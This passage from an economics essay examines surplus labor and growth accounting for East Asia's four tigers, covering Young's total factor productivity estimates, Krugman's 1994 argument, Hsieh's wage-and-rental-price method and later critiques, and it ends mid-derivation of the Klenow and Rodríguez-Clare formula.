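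A wage rise too small to measure is unlikely to explain the extra work in the lean months. The statistical margin allows a rise of up to 1.9%. For that to explain the extra work, a 1% rise in pay would have had to increase the amount of work a man offered by at least 6%, far more than other studies have found. The men were also not indifferent between working and staying at home. In a related experiment in the same districts, a wage offer 10% below the going rate cut the share who accepted from 26% to 18%.

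It is less clear why the wage doesn't fall when so many people want work. In the comparison villages it averaged about 250 rupees a day in both seasons. Breza and colleagues think that workers may resist pay cuts or act together as an informal union, and they had found evidence of such collusion in a similar setting. In semi-peak months the higher wage appears to have persisted two weeks after the outside jobs ended, and employment was lower. If the wage had been set by the cost of the food workers need to do their jobs, it should have fallen again. So the wage floor in Odisha may depend more on workers' own customs than on bare subsistence. Lewis's model works with either kind of floor, provided it stays at the same level as people leave.

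The experiment supports the weak claim for part of the year and for departures of a few weeks. It provides much less evidence about the strict claim, because the jobs were too short for the researchers to measure any effect on harvests. The researchers also avoided August and December, the busiest months for planting and harvesting, when a labor shortage would have done the most harm. Women did not take part because local custom kept them from traveling to such jobs.

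Some evidence suggests that the seasonal pattern extends beyond these villages. India's rural employment guarantee, a public works program, spread across districts in stages. Breza and colleagues found no detectable effect of the program on wages or private employment in places and seasons where casual work had been scarce. When and where such work had been plentiful, wages rose and farm employment fell by almost 20%. They call this evidence only suggestive, because a permanent program can change what people expect to earn even if they never join it.

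A factory that runs all year takes workers from farms in every season, so the farm's loss should be averaged over the year. Suppose a farmhand adds nothing to output in five lean months and £10 a month in the other seven. A permanent move to the city then costs the farm £70 a year, so the strict claim is false. The factory must also pay enough to keep its workers at harvest, when farms need labor too, and a wage that seems constant in the lean season may then be too low.

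### How much does a move off the farm add?

National statistics suggest that the gain from moving workers out of farming is large. In a 2014 study, Douglas Gollin, David Lagakos and Michael Waugh compared output per worker in farming and in the rest of the economy across many countries. In poor countries, output per worker was typically several times as high outside farming. Part of the gap arose because people outside farming worked longer hours and had more schooling, but a large gap remained after they allowed for both.

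Capital accounts for some of what remains. In the Lewis example, a worker in the capitalist sector produces 2.6 times as much as one in the subsistence sector, but half of that output is the return on £650 of equipment. Another farmhand can produce as much only after someone pays for more equipment.

The other difficulty is selection, because the people who leave farming may differ from those who stay. Suppose more able workers produce £120 a year on a farm and £132 in a factory, while less able workers produce £60 on a farm and £66 in a factory, so both kinds produce 10% more in a factory. If all the more able work in factories and all the less able on farms, output per worker is £132 in factories and £60 on farms, a ratio of 2.2. Comparing the sectors would suggest that moving a farmhand to a factory would more than double that person's output, when it would add only £6. Correcting for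 schooling helps only if schooling captures the difference in ability, and often it won't.

Following the same people as they change jobs helps separate the effect of the job from the ability of the worker. Joan Hamory and co-authors did this in a 2021 study using long-running surveys in Indonesia and Kenya, and most of the apparent gain from leaving farming disappeared. If those results hold elsewhere, much of the gap in national statistics reflects differences between the people who farm and those who don't, and moving more people out of farming would raise output far less than the gap suggests.

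There are reasons not to accept that conclusion fully. People who move are not a random sample, and those who stayed might have gained more or less by moving. More important for Lewis's argument, a migrant's gain in income can differ greatly from the country's gain in output. The fifth adult on Lewis's farm gives up a £100 share of the harvest for a wage of £130, so a survey that follows this person would record a 30% increase. The farm loses only £20 of output, and the factory gains at least the £130 it pays, so the country gains at least £110. The relatives who stay receive £80 of that, which a survey of migrants' earnings would not count.

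Breza and colleagues also argue that wage gaps are a poor guide to productivity differences when many people cannot find work at the going wage. A man in Odisha who would otherwise spend the lean season selling firewood may add a good deal to output by taking a factory job, even if he is no more productive there than he would be in a steady job at home. How much he adds over a year depends on how much output his village loses without him at planting and harvest, which neither the Odisha experiment nor the migrant surveys measured.

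## How much of East Asia's growth did labor and capital account for?

Many workers in South Korea and Taiwan left farming. Between 1966 and 1990, employment outside farming grew about 5% a year in both, much faster than the total workforce. Hong Kong and Singapore had hardly any farmers to move, yet their economies grew nearly as fast. In the early 1990s, Alwyn Young calculated how much of the growth in all four economies came from additional labor and capital.

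### Two cities with the same growth and different investment

Young (1992), in *A Tale of Two Cities*, began with Hong Kong and Singapore because they were alike. Both were ports that had grown up under British rule, and most of their people were Chinese immigrants or their descendants. Their incomes per person were about the same in 1960 and grew about 6% a year for the next 25 years.

At international prices, investment in Singapore rose from 9% of output in 1960 to 43% in 1984, while in Hong Kong it stayed around 20%. Singapore's government forced people to save. By 1984 workers and employers each had to pay 25% of wages into a state fund, which lent nearly all its money to the government. The government also attracted foreign companies with long tax holidays. Hong Kong's colonial government mostly left investment to private firms.

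Output rose 4.4-fold in Hong Kong between 1971 and 1990 and 4.7-fold in Singapore between 1970 and 1990. Over the same years, Hong Kong's capital stock grew fivefold and Singapore's elevenfold. In Young's simplest calculation, total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for 35% of growth in Hong Kong and −8% in Singapore. The negative figure means Singapore's output grew less than its additional labor and capital should have produced on their own. Singaporeans gave up far more consumption than people in Hong Kong for hardly any additional growth.

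The return on capital followed the same pattern. Young estimated it by dividing capital owners' income by the estimated value of the capital, correcting for wear and price changes. In Singapore the real return fell from about 40% a year in the late 1960s to between 7 and 13% for most of the 1980s. In Hong Kong it fluctuated but was still above 20% in the mid-1980s. But if Young overestimated Singapore's capital stock, the return fell less and TFP grew more than he estimated. Chang-Tai Hsieh later put Singapore's TFP growth at 2.2% a year (cited in Parker 2010, *Empirical Evidence on Economic Growth*).

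Singapore changed industries unusually fast, so it may have scrapped machines long before they wore out, and the standard method would still count them. Young tested whether this made the comparison unfair by repeating the calculation with faster depreciation. If 30% of all capital had become useless each year, TFP would have accounted for 4% of Singapore's growth. Even at 100%, it would have accounted for only 12%.

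Young attributed Singapore's weak productivity growth to changing industries too quickly. In his model, workers and managers get better at making a product the longer they make it, and a country that keeps moving on to harder products gives up those gains. Singapore made no computer components in 1980, but by 1983 it was the world's largest exporter of disk drives. Yuan Tsao had found almost no productivity growth even within individual Singaporean industries in the 1970s, which Young admitted counted against his explanation. He replied that the products within each industry had changed quickly too.

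Hong Kong also started with better-educated workers. In 1966 only 19% of them had no schooling, compared with 55% in Singapore. This fits theories in which education helps a country absorb new technology. But the economist Gary Becker asked Young why, in that case, Singapore's productivity growth had not improved as its people became better educated.

### Measuring the inputs in four economies

In the 1994 paper, Young extended the work to South Korea and Taiwan and measured the inputs in more detail. The table shows how much employment, schooling and investment rose in each economy.

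| | Hong Kong | Singapore | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population employed, 1966 | 38% | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Share of population employed, 1990 (Hong Kong 1991) | 49% | 51% | 36% | 37% |
| Workers with some secondary schooling, 1966 | 27% | 16% | 27% | 26% |
| Workers with some secondary schooling, 1990 (Hong Kong 1991) | 71% | 66% | 75% | 68% |
| Investment as a share of output | Roughly constant | 11% in 1960, 47% in 1984 | About 5% in the early 1950s, nearly 40% in 1991 | About 10% in the early 1950s, 27% in 1975, then about 20% |

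Workers were hard to count. Singapore's labor force survey recorded 1.28 million working people in 1989, and the census a year later recorded 1.54 million. Young used census years and obtained thousands of pages of unpublished tables from the governments of Hong Kong and Singapore.

He then divided workers by sex, age and schooling and weighted each group by its share of total pay. Suppose graduates are 15% of workers but earn 30% of all pay. If the number of graduates grows 10% and the number of other workers grows 2%, the headcount rises 3.2%, but labor weighted by pay rises 4.4% (0.3 × 10 plus 0.7 × 2). In all four economies, better schooling by itself added about one percentage point a year to labor growth.

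Young divided capital into homes, other buildings, other structures such as roads, vehicles, and machinery. To estimate each stock he added up past investment and subtracted wear. He weighted each type by what its owner would have to earn from it each year, which is roughly

annual cost of an asset = its price × (rate of return + rate of wear) − any rise in its price

If investors require a 10% annual return and prices are steady, a $100 house that loses 1.3% of its value each year has to earn $11.30 a year, and a $100 machine that loses 13.8% has to earn $23.80. When a country shifts its investment from houses to machines, its capital input therefore grows faster than the total value of its capital.

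The method needs a figure for the capital that existed before the investment records began. Young tested the effect of his figure by replacing it with zero and then by doubling it. TFP growth changed by at most 0.4 percentage points a year in South Korea and at most 0.2 in the other three economies. For Singapore in the 1950s, he relied partly on cement imports, which implied a building boom. He could not confirm the boom, but he kept it in his estimates because it made Singapore's later productivity look better.

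Young's accounts for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming because land is hard to measure. Earlier studies of the whole South Korean economy, including farming, had found TFP growth of about 4% a year in the 1960s and early 1970s. In one of them, land and farm inventories made up 68% of the capital stock in 1959. Since the amount of land did not change, the total stock appeared to grow only 3.4% a year, although factories, offices and equipment were growing more than 10% a year. Young thought that separate accounts would show extraordinary productivity growth on farms and little elsewhere. His estimates therefore don't cover all of South Korea's or Taiwan's productivity gains.

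### The results

In Singapore, labor grew 5.7% a year and received 47% of income, so it contributed 2.7 percentage points of growth. Capital grew 11.5% a year and received the other 53%, so it contributed 6.1 points. Together they contributed 8.8 points, but output grew only 8.5% a year, which leaves about −0.3 points for TFP. The table gives the same calculation for all four economies, with growth in percent a year.

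| 1966–90 (Hong Kong 1966–91) | Hong Kong | Singapore | South Korea, without farming | Taiwan, without farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 7.3 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Capital growth | 8.0 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Labor growth | 3.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Labor share of income | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Points of growth from capital | 3.0 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Points of growth from labor | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
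| TFP growth, 1994 working paper | 2.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| TFP growth, 1995 journal version | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

All the rows except the last come from the working paper. For Taiwan, the table uses Young's adjusted figures. He removed an assumption in the official statistics that government employees became more productive every year, by 4.4% on his estimate. Most countries assume no such improvement, because civil servants' output isn't sold, so its value is hard to measure. With the assumption left in, Taiwan's output growth would be 9.6% and its TFP growth 2.4%.

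In the version of the study that Young published in a journal in 1995, Singapore's estimated TFP growth was slightly above zero instead of slightly below, but the conclusion did not change. Parker reprints a third set of figures, taken from a textbook and credited to Young, with 2.2% for Hong Kong, −0.4% for Singapore, 1.2% for South Korea and 1.8% for Taiwan. The three versions differ by as much as 0.6 points, so the estimates are too imprecise for it to mean much whether Singapore's figure is just above or just below zero.

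TFP growth accounts for a sizable share of output growth in Hong Kong (almost a third) and Taiwan (about a fifth), but Young claimed that TFP had grown as fast in other countries. He cited estimates of 2.0% a year for Brazil and 1.7% for Mexico in the decades before 1980, and of 3.0% for France and 4.1% for Japan between the early 1950s and 1973.

The comparison with rich countries is somewhat unfair to East Asia, because the rich countries' figures stop just before their productivity growth slowed. Edward Denison's estimates, which Parker reproduces, show US TFP growing 1.7% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 0.1% a year from 1973 to 1982. Hong Kong and Taiwan would look considerably better compared with rich countries over the same years.

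Young estimated that manufacturing productivity grew 2.9% a year in South Korea but only 1.5% in Taiwan, where productivity grew faster in services. Many economists had expected manufacturing to have the fastest productivity growth, since the East Asian economies were such successful exporters. His estimate for manufacturing in Singapore was −1.0% a year, but he called it grossly inaccurate because the country's statisticians had not adjusted at least 40% of manufacturing output for price changes.

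TFP growth also changed over time, which the averages don't show. South Korea's was about 1% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and 2.5% in the 1980s. Taiwan's rose from 1.5% to 2.5%. Singapore's was 3.9% in the late 1960s and negative in the 1970s and 1980s. So productivity growth was picking up in the two larger economies by the time people began to ask whether their booms could last.

### Was surplus labor the main source?

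Capital contributed more than twice as much growth as labor in Singapore, and about the same amount as labor in South Korea and Taiwan. By the usual method of growth accounting, then, labor was not the main source of growth in any of the four economies, and surplus labor made up only part of labor's contribution.

The rising share of people at work added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per person in Singapore, 1.3 in Taiwan, 1.2 in South Korea and 1.0 in Hong Kong. The share rose because falling birth rates left fewer children for each adult and because more women took jobs. The figure for Singapore may be too high. Collins and Bosworth (1996) estimate that its labor force grew 2.7% a year between 1960 and 1994 and its population 1.7%, a gap of only one point. But the two estimates cover different years, and the labor force includes the unemployed, so it doesn't grow when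 they find jobs.

Moving workers out of farming contributed less to growth than one might expect from Lewis's model. Young compared growth in output per worker in the whole economy with growth outside farming. The difference was 0.7 percentage points a year in South Korea and 0.6 in Taiwan, though it was larger at times, reaching 2.2 points in Taiwan in the 1970s. This difference is only a rough measure of the gain from moving workers, because it also depends on how fast farm productivity rose.

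The same movement looks much bigger from the factories' side. Young's growth rates can be split to show where the additional labor came from.

| Growth of labor, % a year | Hong Kong | Singapore | South Korea, outside farming | Taiwan, outside farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Larger share of people working | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Shift out of farming | None counted | None counted | 2.6 | 1.5 |
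| Changes in schooling, age, sex and hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

Lewis counted population growth, women at home and small farmers as sources of surplus labor. By that broad definition, the labor in every row except the fourth could count as surplus, and surplus labor supplied most of the additional labor in each economy.

The usual accounts also treat new workers and their equipment separately, though the two go together in his model. A new factory worker needs a machine, and growth accounting credits the machine to capital. If capital in South Korea had grown only as fast as labor, so that each new worker had the same equipment as the old ones, output outside farming would have grown 6.4% a year with no gain in productivity. By this calculation, adding workers and equipping them to the existing standard accounts for 62% of the actual growth rate in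 South Korea, 67% in Singapore, 56% in Taiwan and 44% in Hong Kong.

But these workers' wages rose, whereas surplus labor should be available at a constant wage. In South Korea, output per unit of labor outside farming grew 4% a year, and the labor share of income rose slightly, so average pay for a given kind of worker must have grown at least 4% a year, or about 2.6-fold over the period. Capital per unit of labor rose almost sixfold, whereas in Lewis's model it need not rise at all before the turning point. The averages could conceal several years of flat wages at the start, and the pay of unskilled workers may have lagged behind, but South Korean employers evidently paid rising wages for most of these 24 years. The evidence for input mobilization is much stronger than the evidence that surplus labor made it possible.

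### Kim and Lau's statistical test

Young assumed that the incomes of labor and capital measure how much each adds to output. Kim and Lau (1994) avoided that assumption in *The Sources of Economic Growth of the East Asian Newly Industrialized Countries* by estimating statistically how output responds to labor and capital. They pooled data from the four East Asian economies and five rich ones (France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States). They assumed that all nine shared the same underlying production function, but allowed each to differ in efficiency and improve at its own pace.

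Kim and Lau could not reject the hypothesis that the four East Asian economies had made no technical progress since the war. Capital was the largest source of growth in each, accounting for 48 to 72% of it. In the rich countries they used for comparison, the largest source was technical progress, at 46 to 71%. They found no sign that the technology of the two groups was converging.

*Economic Growth in East Asia* reprints Kim and Lau's best estimates of the share of growth due to technical progress, which were 14% in South Korea, 15% in Taiwan, 23% in Singapore and 35% in Hong Kong. The data were too imprecise to rule out zero, but that is different from finding that technical progress contributed nothing.

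These best estimates support Young's results less fully than the headline finding suggests. South Korea grew 8.6% a year, and 14% of that is 1.2 points, close to Young's figure. Singapore grew 8.9% a year, and 23% of that is about 2 points, while Young found roughly none. The studies also disagree about Taiwan. Kim and Lau attributed 72% of its growth to capital and 13% to labor, while Young's figures give about 40% to each. Part of the gap may arise because Kim and Lau started in 1953 and included farming. Both studies found that inputs accounted for most of the growth in all four economies, but they are much less useful for deciding which input mattered more or whether Singapore was the extreme case.

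### Krugman's argument

In a 1994 essay, Paul Krugman based a forecast on these results and introduced it with the case of the Soviet Union. In 1957 the economist Calvin Hoover had written that the Soviet economy was growing twice as fast as any major capitalist economy had grown for a sustained period, and might overtake the American economy by the early 1970s. The Soviet government had moved millions of people from farms to cities, brought women into paid work, lengthened hours, expanded schooling and put a growing share of output into new factories. Economists who later drew up growth accounts found that these added inputs fully explained the country's rapid growth. Soviet efficiency had grown more slowly than in the West, and by some estimates hardly at all.

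Krugman argued that if Soviet growth came from increases in inputs, it was not evidence that central planning was a superior system, and it was bound to slow because inputs could not keep rising at the same rate. Economists had predicted the slowdown on these grounds long before it became obvious.

Krugman then applied the same reasoning to Asia, arguing that Singapore could not repeat its rises in employment, schooling and investment, so its growth would have to slow. He made this point before turning to Young's accounts, which showed no gain in efficiency at all. He called Singapore the "economic twin" of Stalin's Soviet Union, meaning only that both had grown purely by mobilizing resources. But he wrote that Singapore had always been fairly efficient and had merely lacked capital and educated workers, while the Soviet economy was far less efficient than the American one and was not catching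 up.

Krugman's argument is weakest where he extends it from Singapore to the other three economies. He conceded that Singapore was the extreme case but wrote that the others also showed "startlingly little evidence" of improved efficiency. Yet Young estimated that Hong Kong's efficiency grew 2.3% a year, well above the 1.4% he cited for the United States in its best postwar decades. The argument about investment doesn't fit Hong Kong either, because its investment share had stayed roughly constant and its capital had grown only slightly faster than its output.

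As evidence from outside the growth accounts, Krugman noted that several of the four economies had begun to export capital. If their productivity were rapidly approaching that of rich countries while their wages were still lower, investors should have been sending money in. An outflow made more sense if capital at home was running into diminishing returns. But Singapore, the most extreme case, had attracted a great deal of foreign money not long before. By Young's figures, it received more net foreign direct investment between 1975 and 1984 than Malaysia, Indonesia, South Korea or Taiwan.

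Krugman treated Japan separately because both its inputs and its efficiency had grown rapidly. Its growth still slowed, from 8.9% a year in 1963–73 to 3.7% in 1973–92. If the earlier trend had continued, Japan's income per person would have passed the American level in 1985, but in 1992 it was still 17% below that level. Krugman used this shortfall to warn against extrapolating trends.

Krugman also used the growth accounts to dispute claims that Asian governments had discovered a better economic system. He argued that if clever industrial policy had caused the boom, efficiency should have grown unusually fast. He thought the economies had grown simply because people were willing to consume less in order to have more later.

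Krugman's forecast was cautious. He wrote that Singapore was unlikely to keep growing as fast as it had. East Asia as a whole would probably go on outpacing the West "for the next decade and beyond," barring a political catastrophe, but not at its recent speed. He suggested that by 2010, predictions of Asian supremacy might look almost as silly as the old predictions about the Soviet Union. He gave growth projections only for China, where he considered 7% more realistic than 10%. At 7%, China's economy would be 82% as large as the American economy in 2010, and at 10% it would be a third larger. He gave no growth rate or date for the slowdown in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and did not predict a financial crisis.

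## Are the low productivity estimates right?

Krugman's forecast relied on Young's estimates, which relied on official investment figures. If a statistical office reports more new machines than firms installed, growth in the capital stock is overstated and the estimate of TFP growth is too low. Chang-Tai Hsieh suspected that this had happened in Singapore, and he used a method that doesn't require measuring the capital stock.

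### Measuring productivity from wages and returns

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, estimated TFP growth from the growth of wages and of the rental price of capital, which is what a firm would pay to rent a machine or a building for a year. The reasoning is that if a country gets more output from the same workers and machines, somebody must be earning more.

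The method should give the same answer as Young's, because all output is somebody's income:

Y = wL + rK

Here w is the wage and r the rental price of capital, both measured in units of output. The wage bill grows at the rate of wage growth plus the rate of labor growth, and the same goes for capital income. Weighting each by its share of income gives

output growth = labor share × (wage growth + labor growth) + capital share × (rental price growth + capital growth)

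Moving labor growth and capital growth to the left side gives

**output growth − labor share × labor growth − capital share × capital growth = labor share × wage growth + capital share × rental price growth**

Young calculated the left side and Hsieh the right. The two sides are always equal if r is calculated by dividing capital's income by the capital stock, however bad the data. Hsieh instead took r from financial markets, adding the depreciation rate to a real interest rate and multiplying the sum by the relative price of capital goods. His estimate depends on the trend in r, so an interest rate that is always somewhat too high has little effect on it. In South Korea, for example, the rate on informal loans was well above the central bank's discount rate, but the two gave similar results.

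*Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth* (Felipe and McCombie, 2023) reprints Hsieh's results alongside Young's estimates for the same years. Hsieh tried three or four interest rates or similar measures for each economy, so the table gives a range for each of Hsieh's results.

| TFP growth, % a year | Young's method | Hsieh's method |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.2 to 2.3 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
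| South Korea | 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Taiwan | 2.6 to 2.7 | 3.4 to 3.9 |
| Singapore | −0.7 to −0.2 | 1.5 to 2.2 |

The close match for Hong Kong and South Korea is good evidence for Young's figures there, since interest rates and wage surveys come from different records than the investment data. In Taiwan the gap is about one percentage point, mostly because Hsieh's wage surveys showed pay rising faster than Young's data implied.

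In Singapore, Young's and Hsieh's estimates of annual TFP growth differ by more than two percentage points, and most of the gap comes from capital. In Young's figures, capital grew about 3% a year faster than output while its share of income hardly changed. This implies that the rental price of capital fell about 3% a year, enough to halve it in 24 years. Hsieh's market-based measures of the rental price rose about 0.4% a year on average. Because capital received about half of Singapore's income, this 3.4-point difference in rental price growth accounts for 1.7 points of the gap in TFP growth.

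Chance errors are unlikely to explain the gap between Young's and Hsieh's estimates. *Measuring the Miracle* (Fernald and Neiman, 2006) cites work by Robert Feenstra and Marshall Reinsdorf, who found the differences statistically significant over periods of 15 years or more.

### Which Singapore data to trust

Hsieh concluded that Singapore's national accounts overstated investment. Young replied to an early version of Hsieh's work in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998). He argued that the criticism of the investment figures was invalid and that other data also showed falling returns. He also found errors in Hsieh's calculations and wrote that, once these were corrected, Hsieh's own data gave results not far from Young's.

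Young's main correction was to include taxes, which Hsieh had left out. A firm that pays less tax can afford to use a machine that earns less before tax, so tax cuts lower the rental price even if interest rates stay the same. Hsieh replied that he lacked the information to include taxes properly, but that a rough check for Singapore showed they could not explain the gap.

In *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, Fernald and Neiman (2010) offer a way to reconcile the two. They divide Singapore's economy into a favored sector, which included foreign multinationals and government-linked companies, and an unfavored sector of ordinary firms. Favored firms got cheap land, cheap loans and long tax holidays. The tax rate that foreign manufacturers paid fell from about 40% to under 10% by 1990, while other firms' rate fell only to about 30%. In the 1970s, government loans to favored firms cost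 about 3 percentage points less than the bank lending rate that Hsieh used. His interest rates may therefore be right for ordinary firms but wrong for favored ones.

The national accounts count everything not paid to workers as capital's income, including monopoly profits as well as the normal cost of capital. Fernald and Neiman estimate that pure profits, or what is left after paying for labor and capital, were about a quarter of Singapore's output and that this share was shrinking. When profits shrink relative to the capital stock, r in the national accounts falls even if interest rates stay level.

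They estimate that falling profits explain about 1.4 points of the 3.4-point gap in the growth of r, and that tax cuts explain 0.9. The shift of capital toward favored firms, which paid less for it, explains another 0.5. The remaining 0.6 may reflect cheap land and loans that they could not measure. They put technology growth at 1.5% a year in the unfavored sector, −1.3% in the favored sector and −0.2% overall, close to Young's result.

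This explanation is more convincing than a large accounting error, because tax records and loan terms support much of it. But Fernald and Neiman used the official investment figures, so they showed only that those figures could be right. They also did not settle the dispute over wages. If Hsieh's wage data and the official capital data are both correct, Singapore's TFP growth was roughly half a percentage point higher than Young estimated.

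Both methods could also be wrong in the same direction. Commenting on Young's first paper in 1992, Krugman suggested that Singapore might have grown faster than its statistics showed. Its imports were worth more than its entire output, because its factories assembled foreign parts. Suppose a factory sells $300 of goods containing $200 of imported parts, and so adds $100 of value. If statisticians miss a 1% improvement in the quality of the goods, they understate the value added by 3%. Such an error would lower Hsieh's estimate as well as Young's, because Hsieh used the same output prices to convert wages and returns into real terms.

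### How easily capital replaces labor

Growth accounting weights the growth of capital by capital's share of income. Richard Nelson and Howard Pack argued in 1999 that this share already includes some of the effect of technical change, so the usual method attributes gains from technology to capital. Dani Rodrik raised a similar objection in 1997, and Young (1998) took up the question himself in *Paasche vs. Laspeyres*.

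The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the Cobb-Douglas function it equals 1, and capital's share of income stays the same however much capital each worker has. If it is below 1, machines are poor substitutes for workers, and the return on capital falls so fast as capital per worker rises that capital's share shrinks.

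In East Asia, capital per worker multiplied while capital's share of income hardly changed. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor may have been close to 1, or it may have been lower, with labor-saving technology keeping up the return on capital by letting each worker use more equipment. Income shares would look the same in both cases, so they can't show which is correct.

Felipe and McCombie used Young's data to calculate how the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor affects estimates of TFP growth. In South Korea, output per unit of labor grew 3.9% a year and capital per unit of labor 7.3%, and capital's share of income began at 31%. With an elasticity of 1, capital deepening contributes 2.3 points (31% of 7.3), which leaves 1.6 points for TFP. With an elasticity of 0.6, capital's share would have fallen to 14% after twenty years without technical change.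 Its average over the period is about 22%, so capital deepening contributes only 1.6 points and TFP 2.3. The lower elasticity therefore raises TFP's share of the growth in output per unit of labor from 42% to 59%.

The same change raises Singapore's TFP growth from 0.1% to 0.7% a year. An elasticity of 0.2 would raise it to 2.3%, and South Korea's to 3.5%. But with that elasticity and no technical change, capital's share in South Korea would have fallen to about 0.1% after twenty years, making additional machines practically worthless. That seems too extreme to be plausible.

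The objection concerns how much South Korea could have gained over decades from capital alone, which can't be determined by adding up the yearly figures. It does not show that Young mismeasured TFP growth in any given year, because the elasticity makes almost no difference over a single year.

There are two reasons not to rely much on the higher estimates. When Felipe and McCombie applied the same procedure to a group of rich countries, TFP growth rose there as well, so East Asia's still did not stand out. The argument also requires an odd kind of technical change. To keep capital's share constant with an elasticity below 1, technology in South Korea would have had to make each unit of labor 3.9% more effective every year and each unit of capital 3.4% less effective. Felipe and McCombie also find this puzzling, and suggest that Young's explanation for Singapore, that it changed industries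 too fast, may apply to all four economies.

### Is the equation only bookkeeping?

Felipe and McCombie's main objection remains that growth accounting only restates an accounting identity. The equation that Young and Hsieh used holds even if markets are not competitive and no national production function exists, so in their view the data cannot refute the claim that the growth not explained by inputs measures technical progress.

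The danger is greatest when economists treat a good statistical fit as confirmation. In a 1994 paper, Young compared 118 countries and found that output per worker grew 0.45 percentage points faster where capital per worker grew one percentage point faster. Felipe and McCombie point out that the accounting identity alone would lead one to expect a figure close to capital's average share of income.

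In another 1994 study, Wong and Gang estimated TFP growth by both methods for 27 manufacturing industries in Singapore. The results matched almost perfectly, and they concluded that they had measured true changes in productivity. But they had calculated the rental price by dividing profits by capital, so the two methods were almost certain to give matching results.

Growth accountants accept the algebra but reply that the meaning of the remainder comes from assumptions about how firms behave, which can be tested with evidence from outside the accounts. The remainder measures technology if firms minimize their costs and face competitive markets. Monopolies or subsidies for some firms introduce an error, but economists can estimate its size. Fernald and Neiman did this for Singapore and found that, despite very large subsidies, the shift of capital toward favored firms lowered measured TFP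 growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But they assumed a production function for each of their two sectors, and Felipe and McCombie's objection applies to those functions too.

Hsieh's work provides another answer to the identity objection. He took returns from financial markets, so his results did not have to match Young's, and in Singapore they didn't. That mismatch led to the discovery that interest rates and the national accounts were measuring different things. A good fit is no evidence for the theory, as the objection holds, but this gives no reason to think that TFP growth was higher than Young estimated.

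### Other choices that change the estimates

Young gave capital a weight of about half in Singapore, although a third is more usual. Capital did receive about half of Singapore's income. Fernald and Neiman found that in the 1980s employees' pay averaged 45% of output and another 8% went to the self-employed. But much of capital's income was monopoly profit, so half may be too high a weight. With a weight of one-third and the growth rates in Young's 1994 paper, Singapore's TFP growth rises from −0.3% to 0.9% a year.

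Fernald and Neiman get 0.5% from a similar calculation but consider it misleading as a measure of technology. They attribute the improvement to labor and capital moving into high-profit industries, which raises the value of output even if no firm's methods improve. That gain should still count in a measure of how much output Singapore got from its inputs.

For Taiwan, the correction may instead lower the estimate of TFP growth. Young later wrote that the labor share he had used for Taiwan was too high, though he gave no new figure. Each five percentage points shifted from labor's share of income to capital's would lower estimated TFP growth by nearly 0.4 percentage points.

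Singapore's statistical office, which does not adjust for schooling or types of capital, estimates that TFP grew 0.7% a year from 1973 to 1990. Young's adjustments for both lower TFP growth by about 1.2 percentage points.

Including farming raises growth in output per worker by 0.7 percentage points a year in South Korea and 0.6 in Taiwan. If all of that difference came from total factor productivity (TFP), Young's 1995 estimates of annual TFP growth would rise from 1.7% to 2.4% in South Korea and from 2.1% to 2.7% in Taiwan. Some of the difference probably came from added capital on farms, so the true increase is likely smaller.

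The estimates depend on the dates chosen. Young's estimate of TFP growth in Singapore is 0.2% a year for 1966–90 but −0.7% for 1971–90, because productivity grew fast in the late 1960s. The official series shows TFP falling between 1973 and 1985, so all the growth it records came in the five years after 1985.

### The range for each economy

The table shows the lowest and highest of these estimates, excluding the case with an elasticity of 0.2. The low figure for Taiwan includes Young's adjustment for government employees, which Hsieh's comparison left out.

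| TFP growth, % a year | Lowest | Highest | Highest as a share of output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.0 | 2.9 | 40% |
| South Korea | 1.6 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Taiwan | 2.1 | 3.9 | 41% |
| Singapore | −0.7 | 2.2 | 25% |

Kim and Lau used a different method. Their best estimates are below these ranges for South Korea and Taiwan and near the top of the range for Singapore.

Even with the highest productivity estimates, additional labor and capital account for about 60% or more of output growth in all four economies. The result is less clear for output per unit of labor, where TFP accounts for about 40 to 50% of growth at the low end in every economy except Singapore, and for 60 to 87% at the high end. Someone who accepts Hsieh's figures for Taiwan could reasonably say that productivity did more than capital deepening to make its workers richer.

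The estimates differ little for Hong Kong and South Korea, by less than one percentage point a year. They differ by nearly two points for Taiwan, where the answer depends mostly on which wage data are right. The gap is almost three points for Singapore, so its productivity may not have grown, or may have grown about as fast as Hong Kong's. The evidence on taxes and profits favors a figure in the lower half of Singapore's range, perhaps between −0.5% and 1% a year.

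## Does growth accounting show what caused the growth?

Young ended his 1994 paper by suggesting that the rise in East Asian living standards might be "primarily the result of one-shot increases in output" from more people working, more schooling, more investment and the move out of farming. Even if every figure in his tables is right, this claim about causes could be wrong, because some of the investment might not have happened without rising productivity.

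### Investment that follows productivity

Suppose a worker has $30,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year, and capital earns one-third of income. The equipment then returns about 11% a year before wear and tear. A better method raises output by 2%, to $10,200. The equipment now earns a higher return, so firms buy more until the return falls back to 11%. By then the worker has $30,900 of equipment and produces $10,300.

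Output has risen 3%. In growth accounting, one percentage point of that counts as capital's contribution, even though nobody would have bought the extra $900 of equipment without the new method.

Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare (1997), in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics*, argue that capital of this kind should count as a result of productivity. Their method starts from the same Cobb-Douglas function:

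Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Dividing both sides by Y^α, raising them to the power 1/(1−α) and dividing by L gives

Y/L = A^(1/(1−α)) × (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

Output per worker now depends on productivity and on the ratio of capital to output, instead of on capital per worker. In growth rates:

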